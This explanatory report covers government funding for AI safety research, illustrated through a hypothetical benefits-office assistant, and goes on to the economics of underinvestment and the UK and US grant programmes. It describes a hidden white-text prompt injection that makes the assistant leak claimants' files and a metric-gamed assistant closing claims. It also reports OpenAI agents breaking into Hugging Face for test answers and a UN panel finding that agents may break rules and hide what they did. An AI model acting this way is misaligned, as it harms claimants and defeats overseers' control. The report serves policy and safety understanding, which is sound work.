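# Government funding for AI safety research: alignment, prompt injection, data extraction and watermarking

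## The four problems and the research meant to solve them

AI safety research studies how to keep AI systems from causing harm, whether through their own faults or through misuse. Governments fund part of it through grants to universities, public institutes and companies. The four problems covered here are how to make AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend (alignment), ignore instructions that an attacker has inserted into the material they read (protection against prompt injection), keep private information private (protection against data extraction), and produce text, images and sound that people can later recognise as machine-made (watermarking and detection).

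A hypothetical case illustrates all four problems. An office that pays housing or disability benefits installs an AI assistant that reads claimants' emails, searches case files, drafts letters and marks cases as closed. The office bought a general-purpose language model and paid a contractor to train it further on ten years of office records.

### Language models and agents

A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, using a neural network, a very large set of numbers called weights that determine which output follows from which input. An algorithm, rather than a person, sets these weights during training. In the first stage, pre-training, the model predicts the next word in enormous amounts of text, and after each guess the algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right word slightly more likely. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised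 chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The resulting model continues text fluently but is not yet much use as an assistant, because it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer.

Post-training turns the model into something people can use. Developers show the model examples of good answers, and then often apply reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores can come from people or from an automatic check, such as whether code runs correctly.

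On its own, such a model only produces text. An AI agent is a system that uses tools to pursue a goal over several steps, with little or no human oversight. Suppose a claimant emails to ask why her payment stopped. Software around the model passes it the email, the office's standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model outputs a request to search for her file. The software runs the search, adds the result to the text and returns it all to the model, which may request another search or draft a reply. This loop continues, without a caseworker having to approve each step, until the model outputs a message that the task is finished. The model receives the office's instructions and the claimant's email as parts of the same text.

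### Alignment

The office wanted shorter queues, so the contractor scored the assistant during training on how many cases it closed per day. It now closes any claim that is missing a tenancy document, whereas a caseworker would have written to ask for it. There was no attack or software bug. The assistant does well on the measure used to train it, but the contractor chose the wrong measure.

Alignment is research on making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. The word also refers to the property this research aims for. Whose intentions count is a separate question, and Bengio and colleagues allow for those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. In the benefits office these can differ, since a manager may want speed while a claimant wants the right decision.

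The assistant's fault is an example of goal misspecification, in which the developer trains a system towards a stand-in for the real goal and the system meets the stand-in without meeting the goal. A better scoring method does not always help. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. A system can also learn the wrong goal even when the scoring is sound, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. One team trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. The benefits assistant could fail the same way even if the contractor rewarded only correct decisions. If every incomplete claim in the old records also happened to deserve rejection, the assistant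 could learn to reject claims simply for being incomplete.

A funded alignment project would try to produce a training method, such as a way to score decisions that are too numerous or complicated for caseworkers to check individually. The project would also need to test the method on cases unlike those in training, because the failure in the coin experiment appeared only after researchers moved the coin.

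Bengio and colleagues, who reviewed evidence published before December 2025, call alignment an open scientific problem. Developers rely mainly on human ratings, so the raters' errors carry over into the model. Models trained this way sometimes flatter their users. Early evidence also suggests that more capable systems are more likely to find and exploit scoring errors that reward the wrong behaviour.

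In July 2026 AI agents from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, apparently to find the answers to a test they were taking. This is stronger evidence than a laboratory demonstration because the intrusion was real, but the agents' situation was still quite different from work in a benefits office. The test measured hacking ability and was designed with weak guardrails. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* reports that a United Nations scientific panel concluded in September that agents trained by today's methods may end up with goals nobody gave them, break safety rules they are aware of and hide what they have done. The panel is not fully independent of the *International AI Safety Report*, since Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the panel and chairs the report.

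### Prompt injection

An email arrives with an ordinary question about a rent payment. It also contains an instruction below the signature, in white text on a white background, for the assistant to approve the claim and send the last ten applicants' files to an outside address. A caseworker would not see the instruction, but the assistant processes it with the rest of the email and sends the files.

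Prompt injection is an attack in which an AI system follows instructions contained in text it was only meant to read, such as an email or a web page. Conventional software usually keeps data and instructions apart. A spreadsheet, for example, does not carry out a sentence typed into a cell. A language model has no such built-in separation. It receives an office manager's rules and a claimant's email in one sequence, and only its training inclines it to follow the rules and treat the email as something to read. The attacker needs the office's email address but no password. Unlike "jailbreaking", in which the user tries to persuade a system to ignore its own safeguards, prompt injection is an attack on the user.

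The attack is worth attempting because the agent has tools. A chatbot that followed the hidden instruction would print something foolish, but an agent that can read files and send email can leak ten people's medical histories.

A funded project would try to design a system that stays secure even when a prompt injection gets past the model. For example, the part of the assistant that reads incoming mail might be unable to send files. The project would also need tests that imitate attackers. Some of that work happens inside government. Bengio and colleagues mention new evaluations of agent hijacking from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

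According to developers' own figures in the same survey, the rate at which prompt injection succeeded within ten attempts fell across major models released between May 2024 and August 2025 but stayed relatively high. An attacker who can send emails all day can make many more than ten attempts, so the figures probably overstate how well the defences work. These attacks arrive in content that neither the user nor the developer controls, such as the mail the benefits office has to read. Bengio and colleagues think this makes them particularly hard to stop.

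### Data extraction

Suppose someone gives an office's AI assistant the opening words of a letter the office sent in 2019 and asks it to continue. The continuation includes a real man's diagnosis and home address. The assistant produced this text from the model's weights without searching the case files, where access rules would have blocked the request.

This is possible because training rewards the model for predicting the next word of the office's records. For some passages, especially those that recur many times, the weights end up holding something close to a copy. Deleting the man's file from the database does not remove that copy from the weights.

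Data extraction means obtaining private or protected information from an AI system, especially text that the model memorised from its training data. The hidden line in the email also exposed private files, but it did so through a tool. The office could have prevented that by restricting the tool, but such restrictions do not protect a record stored in the model itself.

A funded project here would try to produce a privacy guarantee. The best-known kind is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change what a model outputs. If the contractor trained the assistant twice, once with the man's file and once without it, the guarantee would cap how far the probability of any given output could differ between the two versions. If the cap is tight, the two versions behave almost identically, so nobody can learn much about what his file adds, whatever they type.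 A filter that blocks known tricks offers no comparable guarantee against new ones.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contains little about the state of this problem. Bengio and colleagues limited the edition to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and left out privacy as a topic, which the 2025 edition had covered. They do list extracting sensitive information among the aims of people who attack AI systems, and they note that careful selection of training data can reduce privacy violations. The thin coverage results from the edition's scope and doesn't mean that anyone has solved the problem.

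### Watermarking and detection

Claimants begin to receive letters asking them to confirm their bank details. Fraudsters wrote the letters with a language model, and they read exactly like the real ones the assistant writes for the office.

In this case, the assistant has done nothing wrong. Alignment, prompt injection and data extraction concern what an AI system does, while watermarking and detection concern what other people can know about its output. Even if engineers repaired every fault in the assistant, a claimant with two letters could still have no way to choose between them.

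People are poor judges in such cases. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which participants took a model's text for a human's 77% of the time after a five-minute conversation, and another in which listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speakers 80% of the time. An expert panel convened by Stanford University concluded in November 2026 that photographs and recordings are no longer reliable proof, according to Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026). The panel cites FBI figures that put US losses to scams and internet crime at almost $21 billion in 2025, up 26% in a year, and attributes much of the rise to AI. That attribution is the panel's judgement rather than a count, since the total covers far more than AI-generated fakes.

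A watermark is a statistical or hidden signal that a generator adds to content while creating it, and that a detector with the right key or model can find. In text, it can be a preference for certain words that is too slight for readers to notice but that a program can detect by counting them. In images it is a pattern across the pixels, and in audio it is a pattern in the sound wave. A provenance record is signed information attached to a file about how the file was made and edited. Other detectors work without a watermark by looking for traces that AI generators tend to leave.

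A funded project would try to produce a detector with known error rates, but its usefulness would also depend on which signal it detects. A watermark can show that a machine wrote a letter, but that wouldn't help the claimant tell the two letters apart, because a machine wrote both. If the fraudsters use the same commercial model as the office, both letters may carry the same watermark. A record signed with the office's own key would be more helpful, as long as the letter stays in digital form.

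Bengio and colleagues judge these tools useful but unreliable. Skilled people can remove or forge watermarks, and one study found that deepfake detectors did about 50% worse on fakes in circulation than on the standard test collections. In another study, warning labels on AI-generated videos raised the share that viewers correctly identified from 10.7% to only 21.6%. Combining methods works better than using any one alone.

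### What counts as funding for safety research

Plenty of publicly funded AI research would benefit the same office without addressing any of these problems. A project might teach the assistant to read handwriting or let it run on cheaper chips. Such general AI research extends what a system can do or lowers its cost. Safety research examines whether the system does what people intended, whether it still does so under attack, and whether outsiders can check. Funders treat the two as separate efforts. For example, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) records a meeting that Singapore organised to drive public and private investment in safety research, so that this research keeps pace with advances in capability.

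Safety research overlaps with other AI work. Training on human ratings, for example, is a safety method that also makes chatbots more helpful and so easier to sell. Labels vary too. *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025) suggests that US agencies could move 5–10% of their existing AI research funds into "assurance and security", a category that includes the behaviour of AI agents, but also the protection of chips and data centres against theft and tests of whether models could assist with weapons. Any total for safety spending therefore depends on which work it includes.

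Research funding also differs from regulation and procurement. A law could require the office to tell claimants that a machine drafted their letters, but it would not supply a detector for machine-written text. When buying an assistant, the office could require in the contract that it withstand hidden instructions. Suppliers would then compete to offer the best defence available, which may not be good enough. A research grant pays people to find out whether a better defence is possible, which it may not be. Advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product that does not exist yet, fall between procurement and research funding. Kraprayoon recommends them for technologies with clear technical milestones.

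Governments may need all of these together, because research helps only if people use the results. Bengio and colleagues point out that even effective safeguards do not ensure safety, since developers differ in which ones they adopt and how well they apply them. A grant could produce an excellent defence against hidden instructions, and the benefits office might still keep using its existing assistant.

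## Whether public money is needed

Companies that sell AI systems have a reason to fund some safety research, because customers avoid products that leak their files or give them reckless advice. The case for public money is that companies fund too little of this research, since much of the benefit goes to people who don't pay them for it.

### Why a company stops too early

A developer deciding how much safety research to fund would start with the most useful project and stop when the next one would cost more than it brought in. The developer counts only its own gains, such as extra sales and fewer lawsuits. Rivals that can copy the method and bystanders who never use an AI system also gain, but they don't pay the developer. Economists call such uncompensated gains and losses externalities.

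Suppose a developer can choose among five projects that each cost $10 million. The figures are invented.

| Project | Gain to the developer | Gain to everyone else | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $25 million | $30 million | $55 million |
| 2 | $14 million | $24 million | $38 million |
| 3 | $8 million | $16 million | $24 million |
| 4 | $4 million | $9 million | $13 million |
| 5 | $2 million | $5 million | $7 million |

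The developer stops after funding projects 1 and 2, because project 3 would return it only $8 million on $10 million. Society would also gain from projects 3 and 4, which together cost $20 million and are worth $37 million to it. Project 5 isn't worth funding for either the developer or society, so the argument doesn't justify unlimited spending.

A government could pay the full $20 million for projects 3 and 4. Or it could offer the developer just enough to make them worthwhile, which would take a little over $2 million for project 3 and $6 million for project 4. The second option is cheaper, but officials would need to know how much the developer expects to earn, and the developer has a reason to understate it.

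A published defence is close to what economists call a public good, because one company's use of it doesn't stop others from using it and the inventor can't easily keep them out. The developer also pays upfront for the research, including all the failed attempts, and a rival can then adopt the method that worked. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insurance for the most advanced AI, gives the upfront costs and the resemblance to a public good as reasons to suspect that companies do too little exploratory safety research. Companies have a stronger reason to refine methods already in their products.

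A company also gains little by making a product safer if customers can't find out how often it fails or how serious the failures are. This is true even when the customers bear all the harm. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) made both this argument and the one about externalities.

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) modelled where in the industry the shortfall would occur. In the model, one company supplies a language model to several competing firms that build products on it, such as travel agencies with booking chatbots. The firms bear the cost when a chatbot gives a customer bad advice. Both the supplier and the firms can buy extra safety training. The supplier's training benefits every firm at once, but it is less specialised, so *n* of its training examples are worth only *n*^ρ of a firm's own, where ρ is between 0 and 1. At ρ = 0.5,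 for example, 10,000 of the supplier's examples are worth 100 of a firm's own.

Tsoy found that competition generally leads the firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The supplier, however, may invest too little, because it recovers its spending through fees negotiated separately with each firm, and each firm keeps part of the gain. If the supplier has half the bargaining power, charges a flat subscription and ρ is 0.5, then by Tsoy's formulas it buys a quarter of the safety training that would be best for the industry, as long as the firms still buy some of their own. The firms would collectively be willing to pay for more, but they can't arrange this through separate negotiations.

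This is a model, not a measurement, and it leaves out catastrophic risks. Its main measure of welfare also leaves out harm to consumers from accidents. Bulgaria's Ministry of Education and Science paid for part of the work.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) relied on economic theory and studies of other industries because direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking. It also noted that the shortfall in safety research might be smaller than the theory suggests, because a company planning for the long term may hold back a risky model to protect its reputation. The theory and the studies of other industries therefore give good reason to expect too little safety research, but they don't establish how large the shortfall is.

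### How the four problems differ

Developers have most to gain from stopping prompt injection in their own products. If an injected prompt makes a benefits office's AI assistant send applicants' files to a stranger, the office may cancel its contract with the developer. That risk gives the developer a reason to pay for filters and restrictions suited to its own system. It has less reason to pay for a design that rivals could copy, or for a public test that might rank its product last.

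Victims of data extraction often have no contract with the developer. A hospital buying an AI system can insist on protection for its patients' records, but nobody negotiates for people whose details the developer collected from the web. Someone whose diagnosis the model memorised may never learn where the leak came from. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have fewer incentives to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and the leak of a memorised record can be all three.

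The case for publicly funding alignment research is mixed. Customers notice whether a model follows instructions, so developers have a commercial reason to work on that. But methods for supervising systems much more capable than today's have few buyers yet. A company also can't lose more than it owns, so a failure that costs society a hundred times the company's value costs its shareholders no more than one that only bankrupts it.

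Companies have the least commercial reason to fund a watermark detector that works on every company's output. Newspapers, courts and people who receive suspicious letters would benefit, but many of them aren't customers of the company whose model produced the text. That company would have to pay to add the watermark, and users who didn't want their text marked could switch to a competitor. Images raise the same problem, because when someone uses an AI system to make intimate images of a person without consent, the victim suffers the psychological and social harm.

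Large private investment doesn't remove these differences. US firms invested an estimated $109.1 billion in AI in 2024, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank. CNAS still expects some kinds of research to remain underfunded if only commercial incentives guide them. The R Street Institute, which praises the removal of regulatory obstacles to AI, also supports federal research where commercial incentives are low or the payoff is uncertain. Both were writing about AI research in general, so their agreement supports the principle of public funding but is little help in deciding how much to spend on safety.

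Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US policy group, applied the argument to safety after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In *Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack*, ARI analyst Aaron Dorshow calls the science of reliable AI a collective good that the market will not supply fast enough. He blames competition between companies and the difficulty of the research, since developers can't fix a neural network by correcting a faulty line of code, as they can with ordinary software. He says philanthropy is too limited to fill the gap, so Congress should set up and fund research programmes, starting with the Reliable AI Research Act.

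The incident supports part of Dorshow's case. Hugging Face suffered a break-in during another company's test, which is a clear externality. The incident is weaker evidence that public research would have helped, since OpenAI could have strengthened the test's weak guardrails at its own expense. Dorshow's case is stronger for research into why the agents attacked at all, because any developer could use the answer.

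### When the spending would pay for itself

A shortfall in research doesn't prove that a particular programme is worth its price. In March 2026 RAND, a US research institute, published a study of whether a major national investment in research on AI trustworthiness could be justified. Its researchers used break-even analysis, which suits problems where nobody knows how likely the harm is. Under a range of assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs, they calculated how large the benefit would have to be to cover the cost, and then judged whether a benefit of that size was plausible. RAND had published a related report in October 2025 on what must be true for measures against AI risks to justify their costs. Such analysis can identify the conditions under which spending is worthwhile, but other evidence has to show whether those conditions hold.

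Government spending on AI safety research pays for itself if the losses it is expected to avoid are at least as large as its cost. If AI failures and AI-enabled crime would otherwise cost the US $20 billion a year, or $200 billion over a decade, a ten-year programme costing $10 billion would have to avoid 5% of those losses to break even. The annual figure is a high guess, close to the FBI's figure for all US losses to scams and internet crime in 2025.

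However, research can fail, and organisations can ignore its results. Suppose the programme has a one-in-five chance of producing a usable defence, and the organisations that adopt it account for half of the losses. The condition is then:

0.2 × 0.5 × reduction in losses × $200 billion ≥ $10 billion

For the programme to break even, the defence would have to cut the adopters' losses by at least 50%. If the defence took five years to develop, only $100 billion of losses would be left to avoid, so it would have to prevent all of the adopters' losses. If AI losses were $5 billion a year instead of $20 billion, the programme would lose money even with a perfect defence available from the first day.

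The case for spending therefore depends heavily on the size of the possible losses, which is very uncertain. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) cites scenarios in which a single AI incident costs anything from millions of dollars to billions or more. A rare disaster can outweigh all the smaller incidents. If the possible loss were $10 trillion, the same $10 billion programme would break even if it lowered the probability of that loss by 0.1 percentage points. It would be very hard to find out whether any programme had achieved this, so success is hardest to check for the risks that most easily justify the spending on paper.

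The Stanford economist Charles Jones reached far larger sums by considering the risk of human extinction. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum post written with the help of AI, summarises his calculation ("OOMs" are orders of magnitude, or factors of ten). US policymakers value a statistical life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person. Jones concludes that the United States should spend between 1% and 8% of its GDP each year to reduce the risk, even if people care nothing about future generations. The $100,000 is the value of removing the risk, and research may not be able to remove it. The calculation also has little bearing on watermarks or leaked records.

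The illustration leaves out the benefits, beyond avoided losses, of making AI reliable enough for hospitals or power grids, and counting them would strengthen the case for public spending. It also leaves out what companies would have done without the programme. If they would have developed the same defence three years later, the programme deserves credit for only those three years, which weakens the case.

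### Making developers pay

Developers profit from AI systems and create many of the risks, so it seems unfair to make taxpayers pay for safety research. CNAS (2026) recommends policies that would make companies bear the costs and receive the benefits of safety. A government could try to do this through fines and liability, compulsory insurance, a levy, or a rule setting how much a company must spend on safety.

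In Tsoy's model, fines for accidents and minimum safety standards both raise safety investment without using public research money. They also reduce the profits from AI, and a very strict standard could drive the supplier out of the market. Subsidies raise both safety investment and profits, but they need funding. Tsoy suggests that the government could recover part of the cost by taxing the companies that benefit.

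Liability works best when a victim can show who caused the harm. Someone who receives a convincing fake letter usually can't, and even when the source is known, courts may struggle to divide the blame between the developer and the company that deployed its model. Liability also gives a company a reason to make its own product safer, but no extra reason to share the method.

Compulsory insurance could deal with part of that last problem. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* considers requiring AI companies to buy cover from a mutual insurer, which they would own together, or from an association of insurers. Either would profit from fewer accidents across the industry, so the companies' premiums could in effect fund joint research. The paper presents this as a possible policy and still regards public grants as essential.

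According to Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2026), Jones suggests that a tax on GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models, could fund safety research. He describes a race in which each company reasons that slowing down alone would change nothing. A tax on every buyer of chips avoids part of that problem, because no company falls behind its rivals by paying it.

A government could also require companies to devote computing power to safety. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that starts with 50% of its computing power in research on stronger models, 5% in safety research and 45% in serving customers. Taking computing power from customers gives them worse service now. Taking it from research on stronger models delays those models, which gives safety researchers more time but also postpones the benefits to customers. Under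 Gan's baseline assumptions, taking it from customers does less harm if they would receive more than 63.5% of the computing power once the period of rapid development ended. Below that share, some should also come from research on stronger models.

In one version of the model, customers give up the equivalent of about two months of service and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. The 75% is an assumption, so the result illustrates a trade-off and doesn't forecast the benefit of a real rule. Such a rule would be hard to enforce, because inspectors can measure computing power more easily than they can distinguish safety research from other research.

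The fairness argument is a good reason to raise the money from developers, but a weaker reason to let them control the research. A company that must spend a fixed share of its budget on safety can choose the projects closest to its own products and keep the results secret. A levy on developers could instead pay for an open watermark detector or an independent test of agents. Someone would still have to choose the projects, so the levy is more a way to raise public research money than an alternative to it.

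### Displacing private money

Public money achieves little if companies respond by spending less of their own. In the five-project example, a grant for project 1 or 2 would save the developer $10 million and produce no extra research. A grant for project 3 would produce research the developer had decided against.

In Tsoy's model, safety training from an outside supplier can displace firms' own purchases one for one. Suppose each firm wants safety training worth 1,000 of its own examples. If the supplier provides the equivalent of 600, the firm buys 400 and the total stays at 1,000. Safety improves only when the supplier provides more than the firm would have bought. At 1,200, the firm buys nothing and the total is 1,200. Public support for general safety training could likewise save companies money without making their products safer until the support became large enough.

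Dorshow answers the objection with evidence from medicine, writing that research funding from the US National Institutes of Health increased the number of biotechnology patents without crowding out private investment. That counts against the idea that public research always displaces private research, but companies have different incentives in medicine and AI safety. A drug company can patent a medicine based on publicly funded biology and sell it for years, so the public research makes private research more profitable. A company that adopts a published defence against prompt injection may benefit only by avoiding losses. The number of patents also measures invention, not security, and companies could patent many defences while their products remained insecure.

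Displacement can also happen through hiring. *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (Taufer, Mihalcea and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of new AI PhDs taking jobs in industry rose from 41% in 2011 to 71% in 2022. If a grant only moves a researcher from a company to a university to do the same work, the total amount of research doesn't change. The public could still benefit if the university published work that the company would have kept secret. Training more researchers would increase the total, but it takes years.

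The medical evidence suggests that public funding for basic research is unlikely to displace private funding entirely, but we can't use it to estimate how much displacement to expect in AI safety. Funders can reduce the risk by choosing work with little commercial value.

### Advancing capabilities by accident

Some safety research makes AI systems more powerful or more profitable, as training on human ratings did. A reliable defence against prompt injection would let companies give agents access to bank accounts and medical files, so people would use agents for riskier work. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) cites earlier work on how support for alignment research could increase large-scale risks, and advises funders to be more cautious about research that does harm as well as good.

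In Gan's model, a regulator loses little by fixing the share of computing power for safety before knowing how well safety research works, provided that research has no effect on capabilities. If the research also speeds up capabilities, the loss from the same rule can be much larger or smaller than the regulator expected.

One risk of subsidising computing power is that developers can use it to improve performance instead of safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) examined this in a formal model of developers racing to build a new system. In the model, a large enough subsidy to a single developer could produce any desired level of safety. When developers' beliefs about the cost of safety differed enough, subsidising one who thought safety was expensive worked better than subsidising one who thought it was cheap. These results depend on the model's assumptions, and a real agency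 would have trouble finding out what each developer believed, especially if funding depended on the developer's answer.

The spillover objection applies most strongly to work that companies already want. If a project would improve their products, they have a reason to pay for it, so a public grant could displace private money and speed up capabilities development. A watermark detector or a method for measuring memorised data raises much less concern, because neither makes a model better at its tasks.

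### Models, computing power and speed

A government with the right motive may still lack the means to do safety research. Taufer and colleagues cite reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to develop, far beyond the budget of most researchers. Companies also have little incentive to give outsiders access to their systems, especially potential competitors. A university team might therefore test its defence on a small model and never learn whether it works on the models people use.

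Taufer and colleagues want the US government to provide shared computing power, data and software. When they wrote, neither of the two main US proposals, the National AI Research Resource and a Department of Energy programme called FASST, had full authorisation or funding. Most of these researchers work at universities that would benefit, and the US National Science Foundation supported their paper. The shortage of computing power is still real, but their interest is a reason to ask which projects need the most expensive equipment. Mathematical work on privacy guarantees or watermark statistics may need relatively little computing power. Researchers studying how the newest agents behave need access to those agents, which a shared computing centre can't provide unless the developers agree.

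It is harder for public money to produce results quickly. The same paper gives the example of Andrew Barto, whose research on reinforcement learning was funded by National Science Foundation grants and later became central to modern AI. He and Richard Sutton received the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work dating back decades. This is a good argument for long-term funding, but decades are too long to wait if the danger arrives sooner. In Gan's scenario, AI systems progress from automating programming to outperforming top experts in 18 months. A three-year research grant would outlast that period, and safety knowledge protects against more of the risk if it is gained early. Governments that expect such rapid progress would need to fund people who already have access to advanced models, including people at AI companies, and attach conditions on publishing the results.

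## How public money reaches researchers

The way a government funds research affects how soon it gets results and how much it loses when a project fails. It can give grants, run a programme in which officials and companies choose the questions, offer prizes, employ researchers itself, or provide computing power and access to AI models. The UK and the US have current examples of each, although the main prize is still only a proposal in a US Senate bill.

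### Pooled grants

A research grant pays a university or non-profit to study a question for a fixed period. In a pooled fund, several funders combine their money and run one competition, so an applicant doesn't have to write a separate proposal for each.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) leads the Alignment Project, a pooled fund for alignment research. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The fund started with £15 million in July 2025 and by February 2026 had awarded over £27 million to about 60 projects in eight countries. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*. Recipients can also get advice from an AISI researcher and computing credits, which are prepaid use of rented computers or of a developer's models. Private funders may invest in projects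 that could become businesses.

Sixteen organisations support the fund. They include public bodies from the UK, Canada and Australia, philanthropic funders such as Schmidt Sciences, and four AI and cloud computing companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services).

AISI also runs a smaller Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025 with grants of £50,000 to £200,000 for universities and non-profits in the UK and abroad. According to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*, an applicant first sends a short expression of interest, and AISI draws up a shortlist within two to four weeks. An AISI "research sponsor" then helps each shortlisted applicant improve the full proposal, which typically takes two weeks. AISI decides within four weeks of receiving it. On this timetable, the whole process takes eight to ten weeks.

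AISI pays monthly in arrears, after the recipient has reported on its milestones. On a £120,000 project lasting a year, a university might spend £10,000 in the first month, report its progress and then claim the money back. A large university can easily wait for the money, but a two-person non-profit may not be able to. AISI considers advance payments only in exceptional circumstances.

The choice of milestones affects which projects researchers propose. If the milestone is a working defence, researchers have a reason to promise something easy. They can attempt something difficult if the milestone is to run an experiment, because AISI then pays even when the experiment shows that a defence doesn't work.

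AISI asks Challenge Fund applicants to propose research that would not happen without the grant. This is the right test for displacement, but applicants know better than AISI whether the research would happen anyway, and they have a reason to say it wouldn't. The claim is easier to believe from a mathematician working on privacy guarantees than from a team whose industrial partner already sells the product. A sponsor who has spent two weeks helping to improve a proposal is not the best person to judge it, so other staff should decide whether to fund it.

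AISI's first grant scheme, the Systemic Safety Grants, supports 20 projects on how AI could disrupt the systems that depend on it, such as financial markets, healthcare and energy grids. The scheme is now closed to new applications.

US government funders sometimes give a large sum to a university institute, which then makes small grants. The National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gave $20 million to TRAILS, a group of four universities that studies trustworthy AI. In August 2026 TRAILS awarded just over $515,000 to five projects, in grants of $40,000 to $160,000 (Ventsias, 2026, *$515K in Seed Grants Awarded by UMD-led Coalition*). The grants are meant to produce early results that help the teams compete for larger awards. They suit untested ideas, but a team that succeeds has to find another funder.

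Recipients of Alignment Project grants may find it hard to plan long-term work. AISI has closed applications and considers a similar programme unlikely in 2026, though it expects to run other academic grant programmes. A professor who takes on a doctoral student for four years can't rely on a fund that may not open again.

The Alignment Project began under Keir Starmer's government. His successor as prime minister, Andy Burnham, has increased support for AISI itself. On 24 October 2026, four days before the budget, the government announced an additional £120 million for the institute, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports that the money is for AISI's testing and research. It won't necessarily fund another round of grants for outside researchers.

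### When developers help to pay

Through the Alignment Project, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft help fund research on the kind of systems they sell. This appeals to the government because developers pay part of the cost without a tax or levy. It also moves some of their money to researchers outside the companies, who are more likely to publish what they find.

OpenAI has said that its money does not affect which projects the fund selects. If so, OpenAI can't block a proposal that might embarrass it. But a company can influence research without voting on proposals, such as by suggesting topics before the competition opens. A fund could then choose fairly among proposals for improving today's training methods without inviting one on whether developers should abandon them. Applicants may also avoid certain subjects on their own. A researcher who hopes for more computing credits or a job at OpenAI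 has a reason to pick a topic the company will like, even if nobody there reads the application.

A company could also stop contributing after an unwelcome result. The Alignment Project has sixteen supporters and could probably survive losing one. OpenAI also has no reason to protect Anthropic from criticism. But competition between the companies helps less when their interests coincide. For example, none of them would profit from evidence for an expensive rule that applied to them all.

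AISI has a conflict of interest because it tests the most powerful AI models before their release, and some of the companies that make those models help fund its grants. That doesn't mean the money has changed a test result, but AISI has more to lose from a quarrel with developers because it needs them for grant money as well as access.

The risk that company funding will influence results varies with the project. Anyone with the training can check a proof about the limits of a privacy method, whoever paid for it. A comparison of how often each company's agent obeys hidden instructions is more open to influence, because the result could affect sales and the researchers must decide which attacks to include. The government has a good reason to fund such comparisons by itself. For other projects, it could ask companies to commit several years of funding in advance and give up any right to approve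 publications.

### A managed forum

In June 2026 the US government launched AI Forge, a programme in which officials and AI companies choose the research questions and university teams compete to answer them. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, developed AI Forge with NSF, and both worked closely with NIST's centre for AI testing and standards, now called CAISSI.

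DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) justifies the programme by arguing that private industry neglects many AI problems in national security because they have no immediate commercial use. The argument is strongest for problems that only the military and intelligence agencies have. Ordinary companies also want agents that resist attack, so AI Forge could displace some private spending on developing them.

In January 2026 eight leading AI companies met chief AI officers from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies to agree on what to study. DARPA's *AI Forge* lists the 15 resulting challenges, five in each of three areas:

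- interpretability, or making a system's behaviour and decisions understandable to people;
- AI control, or making systems carry out human intent and stay within set limits;
- adversarial robustness, or keeping systems working as intended while someone deliberately attacks them.

Several of the challenges match problems in the benefits office. One concerns models trained towards the wrong goal, and the aim is to build models that recognise when they are unsure and stop to ask a person. An assistant built this way might ask a caseworker about a missing tenancy document instead of closing the claim. Another concerns sandboxes, restricted environments that limit what an agent can do and where it can send information. Designers must assume that the agent may be untrustworthy. Since checking every action would be too slow, DARPA suggests requiring approval only for high-stakes actions and checking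 others afterwards or by statistical audit.

A third challenge concerns attackers that use AI to send thousands of probes per second and learn from the replies. DARPA wants defences that adapt during the attack and make it more expensive. None of the 15 challenges is about watermarking. One covers the provenance of an AI system's own code, data and updates, but that wouldn't help a claimant who receives a suspicious letter.

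The selection process has more stages than an ordinary grant competition, according to *About AI Forge* from GovSignals, which runs the programme's online platform. In each cycle, a university may submit one proposal of up to five pages, addressing one challenge. Riverside Research, which administers the competition, passes the proposals to a Governing Council. The council invites some teams to a "Pitch Day" and then chooses the winners. Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each winning university, and the team has 12 months to do the work and demonstrate the results to the council. Teams should release what they produce under a permissive open-source licence, which lets others use and change it freely.

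DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information from universities, anticipated several awards a year of $750,000 to $3 million or higher. The first cycle capped projects at $1.5 million each, including salaries and overheads but not computing power. A US Department of War release, published in The St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Executes White House Strategy*, puts AI Forge at $40 million. If all of that went to projects, it would pay for 26 at the first-cycle cap or 13 at $3 million each, though administration and computing could reduce either number.

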